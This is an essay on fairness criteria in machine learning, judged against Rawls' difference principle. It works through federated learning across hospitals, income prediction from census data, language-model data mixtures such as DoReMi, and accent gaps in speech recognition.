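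A client can have a lot of data without having good data. Carey and Wu trained a digit recogniser with five clients, one of which had far more images than the others. When the large client's images were mostly clear and the others' mostly ambiguous, the shared model recognised 89.8% of clear test digits. When Carey and Wu swapped the two kinds of data, it recognised 83.6%.

### From the average to the worst-served client

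Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning* (AFL), let an adversary choose the clients' weights, as in the two-player game for a single classifier. Their main worry was that nobody knows in advance whom a model will serve. For example, a model trained mostly on data from expensive phones may run on cheaper ones, whose owners use them differently. AFL minimises the loss on the worst possible mix of clients. If every mix is allowed, this is the maximin objective with clients as the groups.

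In one test, Mohri and colleagues trained a language model on documents and conversations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. AFL reduced it from 97 to 86 on documents, the harder kind of text, but raised it from 63 to 78 on conversations.

They also use a small theoretical example to show that average-loss training can be unnecessarily bad for the worst-served client. In hospital terms, suppose that A and B each send scans that the model cannot tell apart. All of B's scans show a tumour, but only half of A's do. If the hospitals are weighted equally, a model trained on average loss predicts a 75% chance of a tumour, and one trained with AFL predicts 50%. The loss below is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.

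| Predicted chance of a tumour | Loss at A | Loss at B | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (average-loss training) | 0.84 | 0.29 | 50% | 100% |
| 50% (AFL) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |

AFL does help A, the worst-off hospital, by this measure of loss, because the model is no longer overconfident about A's patients. It can't reduce A's loss any further, since A's scans don't determine the answer. But if the model has to answer yes or no and guesses when the odds are even, the change is pure levelling down when measured by accuracy, because B's accuracy falls from 100% to 50% while A's stays at 50%.

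Mohri and colleagues call their aim "good-intent fairness" and warn that it corrects only bias introduced by training, not bias already in the data. Their guarantees also weaken when some clients have very few examples, so they suggest grouping similar clients in large networks. According to *Fairness and Privacy in Federated Learning and Their Implications in Healthcare* (2023), AFL works best in small networks, which makes it better suited to a few hospitals than to a million phones.

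Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, introduced a more flexible objective called q-FFL. It raises each client's loss to a power before adding the losses up:

```
choose θ to minimise  [ p_1·R_1(θ)^(q+1) + ... + p_K·R_K(θ)^(q+1) ] / (q+1)
```

There are K clients, and p_k is client k's share of the data. When q is zero, the rule is average-loss training. As q grows, the largest loss dominates the sum and the rule approaches maximin. In each training step, client k's influence is proportional to p_k·R_k(θ)^q. Suppose A and B have equal amounts of data, and A's loss is 0.4 while B's is 0.2. A then has twice as much influence as B when q is 1 and 32 times as much when q is 5.

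Setting q to 5 on data from a network of vehicle sensors raised average accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients from 43.0% to 69.9%. Accuracy for the best-served tenth fell from 95.7% to 94.0%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. In two small tests, q-FFL was slightly more accurate than AFL for the worst-off group, but AFL's results varied enough between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

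The exponent q has no fixed moral meaning because its effect depends on the task. Li and colleagues used 5 for the vehicle sensors but 0.001 for predicting text from Shakespeare's plays. They suggest training models with several values and choosing among them by their results. A Rawlsian would choose the model that is best for the worst-served client, whatever its q, but Li and colleagues mainly judge fairness by how uniform the clients' accuracies are. So although their objective approaches maximin, they use it to narrow the gap between clients.

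### Distances between clients

Researchers in federated learning often treat protecting the worst-off and reducing inequality as one aim. *Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning* (2025), for instance, classifies protection of the worst-off as egalitarianism and cites Rawls' difference principle as its inspiration. Nakakita, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) separate the two aims in *Federated Learning with Relative Fairness*. They call a guarantee for the worst-served clients "absolute fairness" and argue that it isn't enough, because large differences between clients could contribute to a digital divide. They measure unfairness as the average loss of the worst-served clients divided by that of the best-served. Doubling every loss leaves this ratio the same, so it can't detect a change that harms everyone in proportion.

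When some data are noisy, equalising losses does as much harm between clients as between groups. Erraji and colleagues therefore compare each client's loss under the shared model with its loss under the best model it could train alone. Their method, EAGLE, penalises variation in this difference, which they call the loss gap. Like relative improvement, the loss gap partly accounts for how hard a client's data are. They tested EAGLE on DirtyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes many ambiguous ones, with clients holding different shares of ambiguous images. A mild penalty slightly improved the worst client's loss gap and raised accuracy from 88.9% to 89.7%. But equalising loss gaps can still level clients down. A strong penalty made the gaps nearly equal, but accuracy fell to 81.4% and even the client that gained most from sharing would have done better alone.

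Clients can also differ in how often they are able to take part in training. In *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation*, Behfar and Mortier (2026) argue that measuring fairness only among the clients present in a round overlooks the others. They instead compare the long-term benefit each client receives per opportunity to take part. This separates the rounds a rural hospital missed because of an unreliable connection from those in which it was available but the server didn't select it.

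### Uncertainty as a measure of disadvantage

Carey and Wu's own method, UDJ-FL, can pursue any of the four principles in their hospital example, depending on its settings. It defines disadvantage by the quality of a client's data. Before the shared training begins, each client trains a model alone and calculates how unsure that model is about the client's own training examples:

```
v_A  =  average over A's scans of  − Σ_c P(c | scan)·ln P(c | scan)
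```

P(c | scan) is the probability the model gives to tumour type c, and the quantity being averaged is called entropy. With two possible types, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 prediction about 0.06. Carey and Wu treat the average as an estimate of the client's aleatoric uncertainty. The client with the highest average counts as the least advantaged.

For the Rawlsian setting, UDJ-FL multiplies this score by the client's loss raised to a power, as in q-FFL:

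```
choose θ to minimise  v_A·R_A(θ)^(1+β)  +  v_B·R_B(θ)^(1+β)  +  v_C·R_C(θ)^(1+β)
```

Carey and Wu set β to 5 in their tests. The power β applies only to the loss, so the uncertainty scores matter less as β rises. In the limit only the largest loss counts, although Carey and Wu state that the rule then minimises the largest product of uncertainty and loss. Even at 5, the loss has a strong influence. On DirtyMNIST, the least advantaged client's uncertainty score is nearly eight times that of the most advantaged, but a loss about 50% higher would increase a client's influence just as much.

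The uncertainty score also measures disadvantage better for some hospitals than for others. A poor scanner produces ambiguous images, which should raise hospital A's score. If A is rural, its scans may be clear but too few. A model trained on a small set of clear scans can memorise them and make predictions with very high confidence, so A could get a low score and count as advantaged. Yet Carey and Wu recommend the difference principle for this case. They acknowledge that aleatoric uncertainty may not always capture advantage, for example when data are very noisy or adversarial.

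### A Rawlsian score that can rise when everyone loses

To judge how Rawlsian a model is, Carey and Wu compare it with one trained by federated averaging. Their score, Ψ, is

```
Ψ  =  change in the least advantaged client's accuracy  −  mean change for the other clients
```

They describe the difference principle as concerned with absolute increases, not relative ones. But Ψ measures only how far the least advantaged client has moved compared with the others. Ψ is zero whether every client gains 5 points or every client loses 5 points. If the least advantaged client stays where it is and every other client loses 10 points, Ψ is 10.

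Carey and Wu tested UDJ-FL on DirtyMNIST and on CURE-TSR, a set of traffic-sign images, some of them obscured by lens glare. Each test had five clients, ranging from one with almost entirely clear images to one with almost entirely ambiguous images. These are some of their results, with accuracies in per cent for the clients with the highest and lowest uncertainty:

| | CURE-TSR, least advantaged | CURE-TSR, most advantaged | CURE-TSR, Ψ | DirtyMNIST, least advantaged | DirtyMNIST, most advantaged | DirtyMNIST, Ψ |
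|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93.63 | 97.10 | – | 87.33 | 96.00 | – |
| AFL | 95.70 | 95.03 | 3.41 | 91.20 | 91.27 | 7.07 |
| UDJ-FL, egalitarian setting | 97.93 | 97.63 | 3.15 | 90.10 | 93.70 | 3.81 |
| UDJ-FL, Rawlsian setting | 87.50 | 75.13 | 8.29 | 86.60 | 90.00 | 6.04 |

On CURE-TSR, the Rawlsian setting has the highest Ψ of any method tested, but the least advantaged client loses 6.1 points compared with federated averaging. Ψ is high because the other four clients lose more, 14.4 points on average. The client with the clearest images loses 22 points and ends up well below the client the method is supposed to favour.

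The difference principle would reject the model trained under the Rawlsian setting, whichever client counts as least advantaged. If it is the client with the most ambiguous images, that client does better under federated averaging. If it is the client with the lowest accuracy, the Rawlsian setting leaves at least one client with an accuracy of 75% or below, while under federated averaging the clients' accuracies are too close together for any of them to be that low. Both clients in the table do better still under the egalitarian setting, despite its much lower Ψ.

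The DirtyMNIST result is closer to ordinary levelling down. The Rawlsian setting narrows the gap between the two clients from 8.7 points to 3.4, but it does so by lowering the better-off client's accuracy, and the other client's accuracy also falls slightly. AFL lowers the better-off client's accuracy too, but it raises the least advantaged client's by 3.9 points. That gives the least advantaged client its highest accuracy of the four, and here AFL also scores best on Ψ.

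These conclusions come from comparing the means Carey and Wu report, and Carey and Wu don't draw them. The results vary between runs, and the least advantaged client's drop on DirtyMNIST, from 87.33% (±2.47) to 86.60% (±0.70), could easily be chance. The drop on CURE-TSR, from 93.63% (±1.46) to 87.50% (±2.98), is harder to dismiss, though Ψ has a spread of 4.78 there. When q is zero, q-FFL should behave much like federated averaging, but on CURE-TSR it gave the least advantaged client 98.07%. Some of any gain or loss over federated averaging may therefore come from details of how Carey and Wu ran that baseline.

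These results count against Ψ and the way the model was trained more than against maximin. A method that fully solved the maximin objective would not leave the worst-served client with a higher loss than federated averaging does, because the federated averaging model is one of the possible solutions. UDJ-FL's objective only approximates maximin, and training may not have found its best solution. Li and colleagues warn that a high exponent can slow training. A developer who looked only at Ψ would miss such a failure, which is visible in the least advantaged client's accuracy.

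### What a client with good data can claim

A hospital that has spent years building a careful archive of scans might object to any rule that uses the archive mainly to help others. It might argue that better contributors deserve better models, or that they will leave if they don't get them. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026) treats fairness towards contributors as a separate category and lists a method that selects clients partly by their reputation and contribution.

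Carey and Wu tested two rules based on desert. Their own rule aims to make each client's accuracy follow the quality of its data. On CURE-TSR, it gave the client with the clearest images 98.3% accuracy, 1.2 points more than under federated averaging, while the client with the most ambiguous images fell 47 points to 46.3%. Under CFFL, an older method, the same two clients got 96.7% and 92.9%. If desert means that good data should earn a better model, CFFL provides that without halving the other client's accuracy.

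The threat that clients will leave is more serious under the Rawlsian setting of UDJ-FL. On CURE-TSR, the client with the clearest images classified 98.1% of its own kind of images correctly when it trained alone, but only 75.1% in the federation. On DirtyMNIST, even the least advantaged client did better alone (91.0% against 86.6%). A client might still stay to handle unfamiliar cases, because the CURE-TSR model that the least advantaged client trained alone was right only 46.4% of the time on a test set common to all clients.

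Donahue and Kleinberg study this choice mathematically. In their simplest model, each hospital wants to estimate a local average, such as its town's rate of some disease. More records reduce the noise in the estimate, but records from another town introduce bias. Suppose one hospital has 6 records and the other 20, the records have a variance of 10, and the true averages vary between towns with a variance of 1. Donahue and Kleinberg report the errors for a shared model weighted by size, and the other rows follow from their formulas:

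| | Small hospital's error | Large hospital's error |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital works alone | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| Shared model, weighted by size | 1.57 | 0.49 |
| Shared model, maximin | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Shared model, maximin if either may leave | 1.54 | 0.50 |
| A different mixture for each hospital | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Maximin gives the two hospitals equal weight in the shared model. This greatly helps the small hospital but doubles the large one's error compared with training alone. If the large hospital can leave, it will accept a weight of at most 24% for the small one, which leaves the small hospital only slightly better off than under weighting by size.

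Rawls' idea of reciprocity offers a reply to both versions of the objection. A large hospital did not earn its location in a populous city, so on Rawls' view its patients have no prior claim to the accuracy that comes with it. But the difference principle allows giving them a better model if this helps the worst-off. If the large hospital would otherwise leave, giving it an error of 0.50 leaves the small hospital with an error of 1.54 instead of 1.67. The inequality is justified because it helps the small hospital, not because the large one deserves it. The same reasoning could justify rewarding effort, if the reward led hospitals to collect data that improved the model for everyone.

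Carey and Wu's hospitals belong to one network, which could require them to take part. It could then use the maximin model, which has an error of 1.04 for both hospitals. The large hospital's patients could complain that cooperation had made them worse off than they would have been without it. Rawls would not accept that baseline, because he measured mutual benefit from equal shares and not from what each side could get without cooperating. Someone who thinks that hospitals are entitled to the benefit of their own records will find this unconvincing, but they would be disagreeing about who owns the advantage those records give, not about how to train the model.

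The hospitals can avoid much of the conflict by each using its own model. In the last row of the table, each hospital combines the two local estimates in the proportions best for it, and both do better than under any shared model. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that with such personalised models, the ratio of a small client's error to a large client's is at most the ratio of the large client's data to the small client's. For example, a client with half as much data as another has at most twice the error. The large hospital still has a lower error than the small one, but lowering the small hospital's error no longer requires raising the large one's.

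### Whether to buy a better scanner

In Carey and Wu's example of the poor scanner, the hospital network asks hospitals B and C to help produce a model that performs equally well everywhere "rather than allocate more funding to hospital A". A rule for training models takes the data as given, so it cannot change that decision. Rawls' principle applies to institutions, including those that decide who gets which equipment. If the hospital network could help A's patients more by replacing the scanner than by changing the weights, the difference principle would favour the new scanner.

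Calling hospital A's uncertainty irreducible can hide the option of replacing its scanner. Carey and Wu chose aleatoric uncertainty partly because more training doesn't remove it, but they also list measurement error among its causes. No model can recover detail that a blurred scan doesn't contain, but a better scanner can record it, so the error is irreducible only as long as A keeps using the old machine.

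Extra weight for poor data could also discourage hospitals from improving it. In UDJ-FL, each client calculates its own uncertainty score and sends it to the server. A hospital that bought a better scanner would lower its score and lose influence on the shared model, and a hospital could gain influence by exaggerating its uncertainty. The network could avoid this by basing the weights on patients' needs and paying for better data separately, much as Fallah and colleagues separate a group's moral weight from the number of examples to collect.

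The maximin objective alone doesn't determine how much to spend on data. A new scanner might raise A's accuracy by several points, but the same money could pay for nurses or an ambulance, which might do more for the same patients. To compare these options, the network would have to measure patients' health as well as the model's accuracy.

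## Income prediction when one group is harder to predict

Some groups are hard to predict even from accurate records, because the recorded facts have little to do with the outcome. In North Dakota, for example, age predicts income much better for non-white workers than for white workers. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) use this case to argue that errors and reductions in error are poor measures of fairness when one group is much easier to predict than another. They propose comparing the share of its possible improvement that each group gets.

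The data cover full-time, year-round workers in the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US government survey. The model is a single straight line that must predict the logarithm of income from age for both groups. The baseline ignores age and predicts the average for everyone. Compared with this baseline, the best line for white workers alone reduces their error about a tenth as much as the best line for non-white workers alone reduces theirs.

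### Four objectives

Let B_g be group g's error under the baseline, and R*_g the lowest error that any available model could achieve for that group alone. Han and colleagues compare four objectives:

```
Worst-group error:     minimise  max over g of    R_g(θ)
Absolute gain:         maximise  min over g of    B_g − R_g(θ)
Regret:                minimise  max over g of    R_g(θ) − R*_g
Relative improvement:  maximise  min over g of  [ B_g − R_g(θ) ] / [ B_g − R*_g ]
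```

The worst-group-error rule, which Han and colleagues label "Rawlsian", is the maximin objective that group DRO uses. *Regret* is the difference between a group's error and the lowest error it could have had with its own model. Relative improvement is negative for a group that does worse than the baseline, zero for one that matches it, and 100% for one that does as well as it could.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposed minimizing the largest regret because the largest group error can depend mostly on noise. In its example, the outcome for group A is always 0.1, while the outcome for group B is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A developer must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as the estimate for both groups, and the error is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome.

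| Estimate | Error for A | Error for B | Regret for A | Regret for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Minimising the largest error selects 0.6, which lowers B's error by 0.03 but raises A's by 0.21. No estimate could bring B's error below 0.25. Minimising the largest regret, which is a group's error minus the part no estimate could remove, selects 0.3. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) also criticises worst-group training for counting this unavoidable error, and calls regret "excess risk".

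Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which minimising the largest regret does worse than minimising the largest error. Suppose the lowest possible error is 0 for A and 0.40 for B. One model has an error of 0.50 for A and 0.90 for B, and another has 0.51 for A and 0.40 for B. The largest regret is 0.50 under the first model and 0.51 under the second, so minimax regret selects the first, even though it lowers A's error by only 0.01 and raises B's by 0.50 compared with the second. Minimising the largest error selects the second model, which Agarwal and Zhang consider "arguably the right choice".

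### What happens in North Dakota

Minimax regret gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but white workers −74% of theirs, so white workers would have been better off with a model that ignored age. Maximin relative improvement gives both groups 57%.

The same percentage represents a much larger improvement for non-white workers than for white workers. The table below puts the results on a common scale, where one unit is white workers' possible improvement, and assumes that non-white workers' possible improvement is exactly ten units.

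| Objective | Gain, white | Gain, non-white | Regret, white | Regret, non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | 1.0 | about 4 | 0 | about 6 |
| Regret | −0.7 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Relative improvement | 0.6 | 5.7 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

White workers can gain at most one unit, so they have the smallest gain under almost any reasonable model. The absolute-gain rule therefore selects the best line for them, regardless of how much non-white workers could gain from another line. Minimax regret instead favors non-white workers, because they have ten units to lose. It improves their predictions until white workers' regret is just as large, which leaves white workers below the baseline.

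A simple formula shows how a shared line can be worse for a group than no line at all. If b is the slope of the shared line and b_g is the best slope for group g, then under squared error, and with both groups' ages and incomes measured from the same averages,

```
share of possible improvement  =  1 − (b/b_g − 1)²
```

A flat line gives a share of zero, and the group's own best line gives 100%. A line twice as steep as the best one also gives zero, and a steeper line gives a negative share. White workers' −74% corresponds to a line about 2.3 times as steep as their best line. The formula only approximates Han and colleagues' model, and the estimates for the absolute-gain rule also come from it.

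The −74% sounds more drastic than it is because it is a percentage of a small amount. When the rule changes from minimax regret to equal shares, each white worker gains about 1.3 units and each non-white worker loses about 2.5. That may still be fair, but the percentages alone don't show that it is. The two groups' interests conflict only because one line has to fit both. If the law allowed the model to use race, it could fit a separate line to each group, and both would get all of their possible improvement.

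Han and colleagues then measured how often possible improvements differ this much. They took all 50 states, divided workers by sex or by race, and predicted income from age, education, marital status or being the head of a household, for a total of 400 combinations. In 27% of these, the two groups' possible improvements were nearly equal, with a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. In 26%, or 104 combinations, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's, and 91 of those 104 came from dividing workers by race.

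These figures show that possible improvements are often unequal, but they don't show that minimax regret usually does harm. Han and colleagues examined a few cases with large differences. When the model predicted income from education in North Dakota, minimax regret gave women 58% of their possible improvement and men −28%. When it predicted income from age in Hawaii, white workers got 78% and non-white workers 24%, so the rule doesn't consistently favour one race. The differences also shrank when the model used all four facts about each worker. In North Dakota, for example, white workers' possible improvement rose from a tenth of non-white workers' to about a third.

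### Groups as bargainers

Han and colleagues defend equal shares with bargaining theory, the part of game theory about how people who can gain by cooperating should divide the gains. They treat the groups as bargainers who each want the lowest possible error and all get the baseline if they can't agree. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed that two bargainers should each get the same fraction of the most they could hope for, and that this fraction be as large as possible. When the bargainers are two groups, this is maximin relative improvement.

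Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that, for two bargainers, only their solution satisfies four axioms:

| Axiom | What it means for a shared model |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No available model is better for one group and at least as good for the other |
| Symmetry | Swapping the groups' names only swaps their results |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying one group's errors by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the choice |
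| Individual monotonicity | New models can't make a group worse off if the baseline and the other group's best result stay the same |

With three or more groups, no solution satisfies all four, so Han and colleagues apply leximin to the groups' shares and use a weaker form of monotonicity.

Scale invariance rules out the absolute-gain and regret rules, but it allows both equal shares and John Nash's older solution, which maximises the product of the bargainers' gains. Nash's solution violates individual monotonicity but satisfies another axiom, that removing options nobody would have chosen should not change the choice. The equal-shares rule violates this axiom. When B's best attainable score was lowered from 85 to 78, the choice changed from Model 3 to Model 1, although the developer's three models stayed the same.

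Individual monotonicity also protects groups less than Han and colleagues suggest when they write that richer models benefit every group. Suppose that A and B could each gain up to 10 points with a model of their own, and that one shared model gives both 8. New data on A then allow a model that gives A 16 points and B none. By choosing at random between the shared model and the new one for each prediction, the developer can trade A's gain for B's one for one. Giving each group the same share of its maximum gain now means about 9.8 points for A and 6.2 for B. B loses almost two points because A's maximum rose, even though the shared model is still available. If both groups started with the same accuracy, the difference principle would keep the shared model.

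The guarantee that no group falls below the baseline is more secure. The baseline is one of the available models and gives every group a share of zero, so the model with the largest minimum share can't give any group less than zero. The same reasoning applies to the absolute-gain rule. It fails for minimax regret because the baseline can have a very large regret, such as the ten units for non-white workers in North Dakota. The rule will push another group below the baseline to reduce that regret.

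### What equal shares leave out

To apply the difference principle, we have to know who is worst off, and scale invariance removes that information. Unlike the maximin objective, relative improvement gives the same answer even if a researcher rescales each group's errors differently. If a new source of noise added the same large amount to non-white workers' errors under every model, their share would still be 57%. Two groups can therefore have equal shares even when predictions are much worse for one than for the other.

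The choice of baseline can also protect an existing advantage. Suppose the developer already uses Model 1, which is 95% accurate for A and 70% for B, and takes it as the baseline. Model 3 would raise B to 75% but lower A to 88%. Under the relative rule the developer keeps Model 1, because A would fall below the baseline, while the difference principle favours Model 3. Han and colleagues advise against using a model that is already a compromise between groups as the baseline. They prefer one that uses no facts about a person, although they also allow an existing model that uses fewer facts than the new one. They accept that a different baseline generally leads to a different choice. Their preferred baseline also differs from the equal shares Rawls started from, because predicting the same income for everyone can be much less accurate for one group than the other.

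Under squared error, random mistakes in recorded incomes don't affect the relative rule, because they add the same amount to every model's error and so cancel out of both the gain and the possible improvement. This is an advantage over minimising the largest group error. But random mistakes in recorded ages make age less useful for prediction, which reduces the possible improvement. If half the variation in one group's recorded ages were random error, its possible improvement would be half as large. A model could then achieve 57% of that improvement while giving the group half the benefit it would with accurate ages. A blurred scanner would reduce a hospital's possible improvement in the same way.

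Missing outcomes cause a related problem. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study cases where outcomes are known only for selected people. A lender, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan. Both a model's accuracy and the best accuracy any model could reach can differ between those borrowers and all applicants. For one pair of measures of accuracy and fairness, Liu and colleagues show how to construct a better algorithm when the recorded data are enough to establish that the current one is inefficient. The new algorithm is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

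Small possible improvements are also hard to estimate. In Han and colleagues' guarantee for models trained on a limited sample, the margin of error is inversely proportional to the possible improvement of the group that can improve least. If a group could gain only one point and the estimate is off by half a point, its share could be wrong by half. The rule is therefore least reliable where groups differ most, which is where Han and colleagues recommend it.

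### Choosing what a language model reads

Comparisons with a baseline have also guided the choice of training text for language models. Developers mix text from several sources, or domains, such as web pages, Wikipedia and computer code, and must decide how much of each to use. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, proposed a minimax rule for this. Some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, however good the model is. In a blog post about the method, Xie (2023) explains that minimising the largest loss would therefore give the most weight to the noisiest text. DoReMi instead minimises the largest *excess loss*:

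```
excess loss on domain g  =  R_g(θ) − R_g(reference model)
```

Excess loss is the absolute gain over the reference model with its sign reversed, so minimising the largest excess loss is the same as maximising the smallest gain. It resembles regret because the reference model's loss is meant to indicate how well a model can do on each domain, but it isn't strictly regret because a single small model won't be the best possible on every domain.

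The developer first trains the small reference model on an initial mixture of domains. The developer then trains a second small model against an adversary that raises the weight of domains with high excess loss. The developer averages these weights over training and uses the averages as the mixture for a much larger model.

Xie and colleagues tested this on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific preprints fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model nevertheless predicted text from all 22 domains better than one trained on the default mixture, and its average accuracy on a set of language tasks was 6.5 points higher. Predictions can improve even for a domain whose share falls, because the model also learns about that domain from other text. Minimising the largest raw loss did not improve accuracy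 as much.

However, Xie and colleagues note that low excess loss can mean either that the model has already learned a domain or that the domain is too noisy to learn. It can also mean that the reference model learned the domain badly, perhaps from too few examples. The method then treats a neglected domain as one with little room for improvement. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference model affects the mixture. On another dataset, they got better results by training a new reference model on the first round's mixture and repeating the process.

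Later comparisons have been less favourable for DoReMi. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, tested several methods on six combinations of domains. DoReMi had lower average perplexity than an equal mixture in three and higher perplexity in the other three, by as much as 6.9 points. They think this is mainly because methods like DoReMi misjudge how training on each domain affects the losses. DoReMi adjusts each domain's weight using only that domain's own loss, so it doesn't account for how much text from one domain helps with another. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, ran DoReMi with three reference mixtures. A much simpler rule, which uses all sources as evenly as possible without repeating any too often, gave better results on average.

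*DataFlex* (2026) reports that DoReMi predicted text better overall than a fixed mixture, but in one test it was the best method on the two largest domains, while a rival was best on several smaller ones. If the domains were groups of people, that would be a strange result for a Rawlsian rule. These tests mostly measure average performance, so they are better evidence about how to train a good general model than about how to help the worst-served domain.

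### Which yardstick to use

Han and colleagues suggest that developers decide which axioms matter in their situation and use the rule that satisfies them. That decision depends on how much a mistake harms people and on what they can reasonably expect. Han and colleagues don't claim that relative improvement is always the best rule.

Minimising the largest group error makes sense when the error itself does the harm and does about as much harm in every group. If a lender sets credit limits by predicted income, a limit that is far too low hurts an applicant just as much even if nobody could have predicted their income from their age. This rule, with leximin to break ties, is also the closest to Rawls.

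Regret is useful to a developer who must justify giving groups one model instead of several, because it measures what each group loses by sharing a model. The loss gap that Erraji and colleagues use for clients in federated learning is the same idea. Regret is a poor guide to which group needs help most, because a group with very inaccurate predictions has zero regret if no available model does better.

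The absolute-gain rule is reasonable when people have some claim to the baseline, for example because it is a service they already rely on, and a given improvement is worth the same to everyone. It works badly when one group has almost nothing to gain, as with white workers in North Dakota, because that group's gain then determines the choice.

Relative improvement is most useful when errors have no common unit. A developer who wants one language model to do well at both translation and mathematics can't say how many points on one test are worth a point on the other, but can compare the share of the possible improvement achieved on each. In North Dakota, both groups' errors are already measured in the logarithm of income, so they can be compared without scale invariance. The only justification left for giving both groups 57% of the possible improvement is that a group is entitled to a fixed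 share of whatever a model could learn about it. A Rawlsian would reject that, because it gives more to the group that is easier to predict, whether or not that group is worse off.

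## Speech recognition and the users it serves worst

If a speech recogniser keeps getting some users' words wrong, they stop using it. A company that trains on its users' recordings then has even less speech from people like them.

In 2023, Anna Katrine Jørgensen and Anders Søgaard criticised the use of Rawls in their field, language technology, with an example from Denmark. The best publicly available speech recogniser for Danish came from a multinational company that was preparing to launch a product there. The company expected its customers to be young and urban, so it recorded people aged 20 to 30 in the largest cities. The recogniser worked well for similar speakers and very poorly for everyone else.

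Jørgensen and Søgaard call this practice subgroup test ballooning. A company first builds a technology for people who are ready to adopt it, because they give quick feedback, and plans to extend it to others later. Its defenders say that faster development eventually benefits everyone. Jørgensen and Søgaard argue that the difference principle leaves a loophole for this excuse, because it permits inequalities that help the worst-off. Testing a product on a representative sample of its current users repeats the bias if most of them are young city dwellers, even though it looks fairer.

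### Is a promise of later benefit enough?

The difference principle requires more than that everyone eventually gains. Suppose starting with young people cuts the error rate for older Danes from 30% today to 20% in five years, but recording older people from the beginning would cut it to 15%. Everyone gains under the company's plan, but it fails the principle because the other plan would do more for the worst-off.

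Rawls compared what people can expect over a lifetime, so his principle doesn't rule out a slow start that brings benefits later. But an 85-year-old may get nothing from a recogniser that will work well in ten years.

Jørgensen and Søgaard themselves see little evidence that early adopters' feedback helps other people, since groups differ in their language and needs. If they are right, test ballooning violates the difference principle rather than exploiting a loophole in it. Their charge is more convincing as a warning that developers could misuse the principle. Anyone can measure a gap today, but the claim that an inequality will help the worst-off more than any alternative would depends on a forecast by a company that profits from it. That seems a good reason to demand evidence from developers who cite Rawls, but not to give up the principle.

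For English, the evidence is mostly against the promise. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. The gap shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the most recent systems.

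Some newer systems recognize certain accents less accurately than older ones did. On one set of recordings, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the version of OpenAI's Whisper released before it. The result shows that a newer system can't be relied on to keep earlier gains for every accent. Whisper's users didn't have to switch, though, since MMS was a different company's product, built to cover many more languages. Developers often don't check for such losses. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports, and only 12 considered accent diversity at all.

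### Three arguments for watching the gap

Jørgensen and Søgaard also make a broader claim, that in language technology the gap between groups matters more than the worst-off group's absolute position. They give three arguments:

- Neglected users drop out. Performance improves so fast for active users that any benefit from tolerating inequality is short-lived, while people who leave no longer influence what developers improve.
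- A large gap suggests that the model relies on spurious cues, which work for some groups only. Young reviewers may use "fast-paced" to praise a film, for example, while older ones don't.
- The best-served users set everyone's expectations. Early adopters write the first reviews, and later users are disappointed when the product works less well for them.

If the concern is spurious cues, a gap in error rates between groups is a useful warning but a poor target. A shortcut caused the large gaps on Sagawa and colleagues' bird photographs, but noisy recordings or too little data can also cause gaps. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) describes a 2020 test in which five commercial recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap persisted when both groups said identical phrases, so the main problem was how the systems processed sounds,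 not which words people used. A developer could also close a gap by adding random errors for the better-served group, which would leave the model just as reliant on its shortcuts.

The gap itself does harm only in the argument about expectations. A speaker from rural Jutland might be less disappointed with a recogniser if nobody had told them how well it worked in Copenhagen. But the developer could prevent much of that disappointment by publishing the error rate for each accent, without making the product worse for anyone. If a gap still made the product less useful to the worst-off, that loss could count as part of their absolute position under the difference principle.

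### Equal performance as an alternative

Jørgensen and Søgaard prefer an egalitarian principle from the philosopher Kai Nielsen. It gives everyone a right to an equal share of income and wealth once society has provided for shared needs, maintained its productive capacity and allowed for differences in what people need. For language technology, this means a product should work equally or almost equally well for every relevant group. The allowance for different needs could justify making it work better for people with dyslexia. Companies could still develop new products, but early adopters might have to wait for them.

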